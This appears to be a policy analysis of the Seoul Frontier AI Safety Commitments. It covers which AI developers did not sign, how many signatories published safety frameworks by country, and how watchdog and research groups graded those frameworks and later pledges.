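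The Chinese government may make some of the decisions that the Seoul pledge leaves to companies. At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open-source AI but warned about how fast the technology was advancing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce a tiered system to balance the benefits of open-weight models against their security risks. Depending on how officials draw the tiers, companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot could have to keep their most dangerous models private, even if they never set their own thresholds.

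## Developers outside China that never joined

Apart from the Chinese and Korean companies, most developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments were not training frontier models in May 2024, so signing would have required little of them. Apple and the laboratories founded since the summit matter more because they may now be at or near the frontier.

### Apple

Apple did not attend the Bletchley or Seoul summits, and in May 2024 it had no generative AI product on sale. In June it announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers. On 26 July the White House (2024) announced that Apple had joined the American commitments. The announcement doesn't quote anyone from Apple or mention Seoul.

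Apple was therefore willing to make a voluntary promise about AI two months after the Seoul summit. The American commitments were easier to accept in one respect, because they set no thresholds and include no promise to hold back a dangerous model. It is unknown whether that affected Apple's position on the Seoul pledge, or whether anyone asked the company to join.

At first, Apple's absence made little practical difference. Apple (2025) described two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Apple trained the larger model on 13.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 8,192 of Google's AI chips. This was a serious effort, but Apple claimed only that its models matched or beat open models of similar size.

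*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, tested Apple's server model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. The model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported when the prompt included five worked examples, and between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures when it was given no examples and had to reason step by step. The researchers thought differences in set-up probably explained much of the discrepancy, and they weren't sure that Apple had published results for exactly the same model. The gap between Apple's model and the more sophisticated competitors was larger than any of these differences.

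In June 2026 Apple introduced five new models. Amar Subramanya, its vice-president for AI, said the most capable one, AFM Cloud Pro, was "similar to Gemini frontier models" in quality, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) pointed out that Apple had released no benchmarks to support this. If Subramanya is right, AFM Cloud Pro probably counts as frontier AI under the Seoul definition, which includes models that match the most advanced ones. Apple designed it for complex reasoning and for carrying out tasks with software tools, which are also useful abilities in cyberattacks.

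Google signed the Seoul commitments and helped Apple build these models, but its pledge may not cover them. Apple refined the four smaller models on the outputs of Google's Gemini models, and it runs AFM Cloud Pro on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. But Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses neither the models Google offers its customers nor the infrastructure Google uses to deliver them. A model trained on Gemini's outputs can gain some of Gemini's abilities without the filters and monitoring that Google runs around its own service. Unless Google treats AFM Cloud Pro as one of its own models, no signatory has promised to assess it.

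Wang and colleagues gave Apple 13% on the American commitments, the lowest score of the sixteen companies they assessed, because they found public evidence for only four of their thirty indicators. Apple belonged to a US government consortium on AI safety, reported what its models could do, and published research on safety and on privacy. It described red-teaming its models but didn't specify which risks the testers looked for. It was the only one of the sixteen companies that hadn't publicly said which uses of its models were inappropriate.

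The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apple because the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, five months after Apple joined, while the other companies had at least fifteen months. They also counted only what companies had published, so Apple may have done more in private. However, signing the Seoul pledge would have added a commitment to publish. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks does not include Apple.

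### The White House companies of September 2023

The White House (2023) secured commitments from eight more companies in September 2023. Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA later joined the Seoul list, while Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI did not. The hosts of the Seoul summit would have known about all five, because the American government consulted Britain and South Korea while developing the White House commitments. All but Adobe had also attended the Bletchley summit.

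The table shows what each company offered at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues chose a flagship model for each company, or a flagship system if the company mostly didn't build models.

| Company | Flagship | What it does | Large general-purpose model of its own? | At Bletchley? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | Generates images | No | No |
| Palantir | AIP | Connects language models to a customer's data | No | Yes |
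| Salesforce | XGen | Generates text | No, its language models were small | Yes |
| Scale AI | Donovan | Helps plan military and intelligence operations | No | Yes |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Generates images | No, its language models were small | Yes |

None of the five was training a large general-purpose model. Salesforce's XGen was the closest in type, but the model that Wang and colleagues examined had 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the larger version of Llama 3, which Meta released a month before the Seoul summit.

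Adobe and Stability AI had a good reason to join the White House commitments, which covered generative models in general, including image generators. That reason didn't apply in Seoul, where the commitments cover only general-purpose models. Image generators can do serious harm, particularly by producing sexual images of children, and both companies have taken measures against this, but such models are unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon or hack into a power station.

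Scale AI is better known for supplying training data and testing other companies' models than for building its own. It red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 and helped create the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of whether a model has knowledge useful for making such weapons. Signatories need tests like this to tell whether their models have crossed a threshold, so Scale AI can contribute to the pledge as an outside evaluator without signing it. The British government invited the company to the conference on safety frameworks in November 2024.

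Palantir's case is less simple. The Seoul commitments apply to frontier "systems" as well as models, and Palantir's AIP lets customers, including armed forces, use other companies' language models. If a signatory built a product like this on a frontier model, it might have to assess the product's risks, as 01.AI might with the software it built on DeepSeek's models. The developer of the underlying model can test it before release, but has limited knowledge of what a customer's system lets the model do. The same question arises with Scale AI's Donovan. On this reading, the commitments would have been relevant even to companies that don't train frontier models.

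The five companies scored between 37% and 50% on their American promises. Wang and colleagues were sceptical of asking such different companies to make the same promises. They noted that a commitment to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. The Seoul organisers avoided some of this problem by leaving out companies like Palantir and Adobe, though they did include IBM and Samsung, whose models were also well behind the leaders.

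Adobe and Salesforce did join the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which suits companies that mainly put AI into office and design software.

### Other developers of 2024

Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, said companies would get places only if they were "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN (2023). The organisers applied this rule loosely. The UK government's guest list includes Sony, Palantir and the drone maker Helsing, but not AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that was training large language models at the time.

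Databricks, an American company that sells data software, may have been the strongest developer outside China that was a guest at Bletchley but did not sign at Seoul. In March 2024 it released DBRX, an open-weight language model with 132 billion parameters, and claimed that it beat the other leading open models. Meta's Llama 3 overtook it within weeks. DBRX was still a stronger general-purpose model than several of the signatories had built, so Databricks would have been a natural candidate to sign that May.

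Two other American guests, Adept and Imbue, were start-ups training models to act as agents. Like Inflection, Adept lost its chief executive and part of its team, whom Amazon hired in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. If Adept had signed, it would soon have lost most of the people responsible for keeping the commitments.

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known language model developer and had attended the Bletchley summit. Its Luminous models were for companies and public bodies that wanted a European supplier. It raised a large sum from German industry in late 2023, but its models fell behind, and by autumn 2024 it had stopped competing on large models and was selling software that helps organisations use AI. Its signature would therefore have meant little by February 2025, when the frameworks were due.

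There is a stronger case that AI21 Labs was overlooked. In March 2024 it released Jamba, an open-weight model with 52 billion parameters and an unusual design that let it handle long documents efficiently. A much larger version followed that August. The Israeli government attended the Bletchley summit, but AI21 attended neither that summit nor the one in Seoul. Its models were not at the frontier, but neither were those of Cohere or the Technology Innovation Institute, which both signed.

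Sony, the only Japanese company at Bletchley, wasn't one of the country's main developers of language models. In 2024 those included the telecoms company NTT, whose tsuzumi model had 7 billion parameters, and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up that was training its PLaMo models. Sakana AI, another Tokyo start-up, was working on ways to combine existing models into better ones. These companies mostly wanted models that were good at Japanese and cheap to run. Naver was doing similar work for Korean and did sign, so a focus on one language didn't prevent a company from joining.

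India's government attended the Bletchley summit, but no Indian company is on the guest list. The Indian developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim, both founded in 2023, were building models for Indian languages, and Sarvam had based its first one on Meta's Llama 2. Neither was close to the frontier in May 2024. Signing would in effect have committed either company to publishing a document, since the more demanding duties would have applied only to models it might build later.

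### Laboratories founded after the summit

Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab is on the Seoul list. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025.

Safe Superintelligence could have joined during the almost eight months between its founding and the last additions, which the UK government's official page dates to 7 February 2025. Thinking Machines launched eleven days after those additions. The pledge has no procedure for admitting new companies, and until the government updates the list again, a laboratory may be absent only because it is new.

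Newcomers matter to this pledge because its definition of frontier AI moves with the technology. A company founded in 2025 can overtake an original signatory within a couple of years, especially if it starts with experienced researchers and billions of dollars, as both of these companies did. The newcomer would then have no duties under the pledge despite building more powerful models, and the signatory might have almost no duties left.

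The founders of Safe Superintelligence said they would release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. A pledge that covered only releases would hardly affect the company, but the Seoul commitments also cover training and development. If it signed them, a published framework might be the only way for outsiders to learn what would make it stop development, since its name and stated purpose suggest only that it takes the danger seriously.

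When Thinking Machines launched, it said it would work to prevent misuse of its models and share what it learned about building safe systems. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets customers train existing open-weight models further on their own data. This is useful to researchers and businesses, but it can also weaken a model's safeguards or strengthen a dangerous ability. The Seoul text doesn't mention services of this kind, so it's unclear how far the pledge would have applied to Tinker if Thinking Machines had signed.

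Neither laboratory is included in the two most detailed public assessments of how developers handle severe risks. The Future of Life Institute graded nine other developers in July 2026, and METR's December 2025 comparison of published frameworks covered twelve companies, all of them Seoul signatories. Either laboratory could still have a framework, published after METR's comparison or in a form that METR wouldn't count.

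California's Senate Bill 53 could still require some of these companies to publish a framework. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish one. Apple is far above the revenue threshold, so whether it must publish a framework depends on how much computing power it has used. A laboratory with no product could train an extremely powerful model and still fall below the revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence could be in that position, in which case it would have to publish a framework only if it had voluntarily promised to, as the signatories of the Seoul commitments did.

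## What the mix of countries showed, and what it did not

The British government promoted the Seoul list largely by pointing out that companies from rival powers had made the same promises. A sceptic would reply that one Beijing start-up does not represent China. The companies' later conduct is evidence on both positions, but it is limited because every country except the United States had only one to three signatories.

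### Who stood in for whom

On the day of the announcement, *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024), from the British security firm NCC Group, repeated the claim that leading companies, "including those from the US, China, and the Middle East", had agreed to a set of safety outcomes.

The list shows at least that companies under very different governments could accept the same text. Zhipu has stayed on it since May 2024 without any visible trouble from Beijing, and two more Chinese companies joined nine months later.

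But a reader of the British press release could easily have concluded that developers in rival powers would now show the same restraint. That would be true only if the signatories included the important developers in each country and did what they had promised.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is a rough guide to which developers matter. It covers nine, chosen mainly by their April rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. The institute also considered whether they were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. All six developers from outside China (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) signed the Seoul commitments. Of the three Chinese developers, Zhipu signed, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

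The list represented China poorly, and China was the country the British government most needed it to cover well. It did include almost every leading American developer of the time. Mistral and Cohere were reasonable choices for France and Canada, since each was its country's best-known developer of language models.

### Publication by country

The simplest test of follow-through is whether a company published the safety framework it had promised. In December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. The table breaks that count down by country and shows how many frameworks had capability thresholds, and how many had both thresholds and conditions for halting development and deployment, which are the core of the pledge.

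| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework | With thresholds | With thresholds and both halting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The American rate is 82%, compared with 33% for the other nine companies combined. Percentages for single countries mean very little, since Canada's 100% and France's 0% are each based on one company. The American lead is larger on thresholds, because G42 is the only signatory outside the United States whose framework includes them.

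Some of this could be luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain it. If the twelve frameworks were distributed at random among the twenty companies, the American companies would get nine or more about 4% of the time. Even so, this doesn't show that nationality was the cause.

A better explanation is that the American companies started ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic all had frameworks before they signed. The pledge required the other sixteen companies to write one, and five of the seven American companies and three of the nine others did.

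Experience with safety work also matters. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the American industry body, have published frameworks. Among the remaining signatories, three of five American companies and three of nine others have. If one fewer of those American companies had published a framework, most of the gap between the two groups would disappear.

The dates suggest that the pledge made a difference. Naver published in June 2024, and six more companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published their first frameworks around the Paris deadline. Six companies in three countries seem unlikely to have finished the same kind of document at the same time without a shared deadline. An early copy of METR's list, from shortly after the summit, had eleven frameworks. NVIDIA's became the twelfth within weeks, and no other company had followed by December.

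The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts for policymakers, also counted twelve frameworks that November and found that implementation "can be mixed". Five of the twelve, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, dated from before 2025, although the update's wording suggests that all were from that year.

METR's total rightly leaves out the documents that IBM and Samsung published, because neither is about severe risks. Counting them would raise the total to fourteen, including ten of the eleven US signatories and both South Korean ones.

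The total does not seem to have changed since, although nobody has repeated the full count. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute checked only two of the eight companies without a framework, Zhipu and Mistral, and neither had published one since. The other six (01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute) have not had as thorough an outside check. Zhang and colleagues also reported, in a paper for a June 2026 conference, that eight of the twenty companies had failed to publish a framework, but they took that figure from METR.

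The last column of the table is more out of date. Four of its six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened their promises to pause. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

It will also be harder to credit new frameworks to the Seoul commitments from now on. The institute linked the latest updates by five developers, including xAI and Meta, to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its law, including failures to follow the developer's own framework. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Chinese companies have no equivalent duty at home, so the gap between American and Chinese companies in publishing frameworks may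 persist for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

### Two sets of grades

Counting documents treats a careful framework and a poor one alike. Two organisations tried to measure the difference.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies that had published safety frameworks, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

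These results became the standard summary of how well companies had kept the pledge. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, reported that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

METR counted ten of the original sixteen companies as having published a framework around the deadline, while the Midas Project counted ten as having failed, and both counts can be true. Six companies published nothing that METR would accept, and presumably all six are among the Midas Project's ten. The other four, including Meta and xAI, published something that the Midas Project thought incomplete. The grades themselves are the opinion of a small campaigning organisation. It is more useful to divide the companies into six that published no accepted framework, four that published an incomplete one and six that passed,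 because this separates companies that missed the deadline from those that met it with a weak document.

SaferAI used a more systematic method in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Its 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that it had reached that point
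- **Risk treatment:** what it does to reduce a risk, and whether it checks that this works
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns

A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A framework that barely touched on a criterion got 10%, and one that covered it moderately well, with important gaps, got 50%. Saying that the company "may consider" a measure scored lower than committing to it. One researcher scored the first three groups and a second scored governance. Two others then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

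| Company | Headquarters | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | United States | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | United States | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
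| Microsoft | United States | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | United States | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | United States | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | United States | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | United States | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | South Korea | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Canada | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The nine American companies average about 21% and the other three average 14%. That seven-point gap is small compared with the 23 points between Anthropic and Magic, both American. G42 also scored higher than seven of the nine American companies, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. A company's home country is therefore a much better guide to whether it publishes a framework than to how good the framework is.

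The study covers only companies that published. If the eight other signatories count as zero, which seems fair for a score of public promises, the median score falls from 18% to between 10% and 11%.

Some weaknesses appeared across countries. No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. But a company that copied the best passage any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is the best practical argument for a shared pledge. Once companies from several countries publish the same kind of document, each can borrow from the others, and none can easily dismiss a measure as impossible when a competitor has already promised it.

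Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria come from older industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers checked whether a framework covered a subject, not whether its measures would work. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind because its framework is more explicit. The Future of Life Institute rated Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta because it also looked at testing and research.

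### Whether signing predicts conduct

All twelve companies that METR lists as having published a safety framework signed the Seoul commitments. Signing is therefore associated with publishing a framework, and it probably helped prompt the companies that published around the deadline. It is harder to tell whether signatories behave more safely in other ways, because few assessments include companies that didn't sign.

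The institute's July 2026 index is the most useful one because two of the nine developers it covers did not sign. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to military work and whistleblower protection. Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who had welcomed the pledge in 2024. The seventh is Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

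Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area and then averaged the six results. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table shows the overall scores and the grades for the two areas closest to the Seoul pledge.

| Company | Seoul signatory? | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
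|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 | F | F |

The seven signatories averaged 1.45, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 0.67. Almost all of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. The other four signatories averaged 0.80. That is 0.13 above the non-signatories, less than half the difference between a D- and a D.

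The comparison between Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, is the most informative because both are Chinese and face the same regulators. Alibaba finished 0.01 behind Zhipu and got the same grades on risk assessment and safety frameworks. If signing had changed how Zhipu handled severe risks, the change should have shown in those grades.

The method favoured Zhipu because signing the Seoul commitments is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, which is one of the six areas. If reviewers had weighted those ten equally, going from zero to full marks on that indicator would have added about 0.07 to a company's overall score, seven times Zhipu's lead. The institute also reports that, when grading frameworks, reviewers gave companies without one some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer thought such commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

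Two more of the ten indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself. They cover whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether anyone there endorsed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the institute organised. Zhipu did well on both, while Alibaba did not answer the questionnaire and had no one endorse the statement.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks it was grading, which probably lowered some companies' marks more than others'. Mistral lost marks because its leaders play down extreme risks, and a reader who shares Arthur Mensch's doubts about those risks would discount that part of its grade. But Mistral also did badly on ordinary safety benchmarks. xAI finished below Alibaba overall mainly because of things the pledge barely covers, such as Grok's sexualised images, and it did slightly better than Alibaba in the two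 areas closest to the pledge. The overall scores therefore don't show that xAI, a signatory, takes severe risks less seriously than Alibaba does.

The reviewers could also judge companies only on what they disclosed, and the institute can't verify companies' claims. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. A company gets almost no credit in an index like this one for tests it doesn't disclose.

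To make the grading fairer to Chinese companies, the institute gave reviewers a short explanation of Chinese regulation. It concluded that poor safety was a worldwide problem, since the three failing companies came from the United States, China and Europe. The institute's selection rules partly produced that pattern, because Mistral was the only European company in the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more bleakly from the same report that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

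A separate measure, of openness, shows no clearer link to signing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, all prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, when Stanford's team prepared the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Most scores fell. Only IBM, a signatory without a safety framework, and Writer, which isn't on the Seoul list, improved significantly.

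The institute's index includes only two non-signatories, too few to say with confidence that signing made no difference. But the evidence is consistent with signatories that already cared about severe risks carrying on as before, and the others doing what they would have done anyway, apart from writing a document if they felt bound by the deadline.

### Who joined the later lists

The Seoul commitments brought American and Chinese developers together, but four prominent later pledges did not. This suggests that Seoul did not start a trend.

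| Later pledge | Seoul signatories known to have joined | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025 (nine developers in the institute's index only) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI in full; xAI for one chapter | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | None |
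| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI | None reported |

The EU code is the fairest test of the four because it concerns compliance with a law that applies to both European and foreign developers. Meta declined to sign it. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on it from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, so their absence may reflect indifference rather than refusal. The absence of Chinese companies from an accord with President Trump is much less surprising.

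The table also shows a narrower group of signatories than the full Seoul list. Anthropic and OpenAI joined all four pledges. Mistral and Cohere are the only Seoul signatories from outside the United States in the table, which includes none of the Korean, Emirati or Chinese signatories.

Practical cooperation has also stayed national. The American members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse or steal them, and dangerous new abilities. The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had done so, without identifying the companies or the incidents. Chinese developers make their commitments to Chinese bodies. Zhang and colleagues report that five companies outside the original seventeen signed the July 2025 revision of the Chinese AI Safety Commitments.

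There are also signs of agreement apart from the signatures. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of more than forty American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the American practice of defining and testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. They also cite evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for frontier risks in much the same way as American and British researchers. The laboratory never signed the Seoul pledge, but its tests come closer to meeting it than anything the three Chinese signatories have published.

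The missing cooperation matters because American developers now make restraint depend on it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first. As the institute describes these offers, they would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms.

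The text that all three companies and Zhipu accepted in Seoul had no such condition. But American companies cannot look up when a Chinese signatory would stop, because none has published a threshold. The institute noted that the new proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The Seoul text left those decisions to each company.
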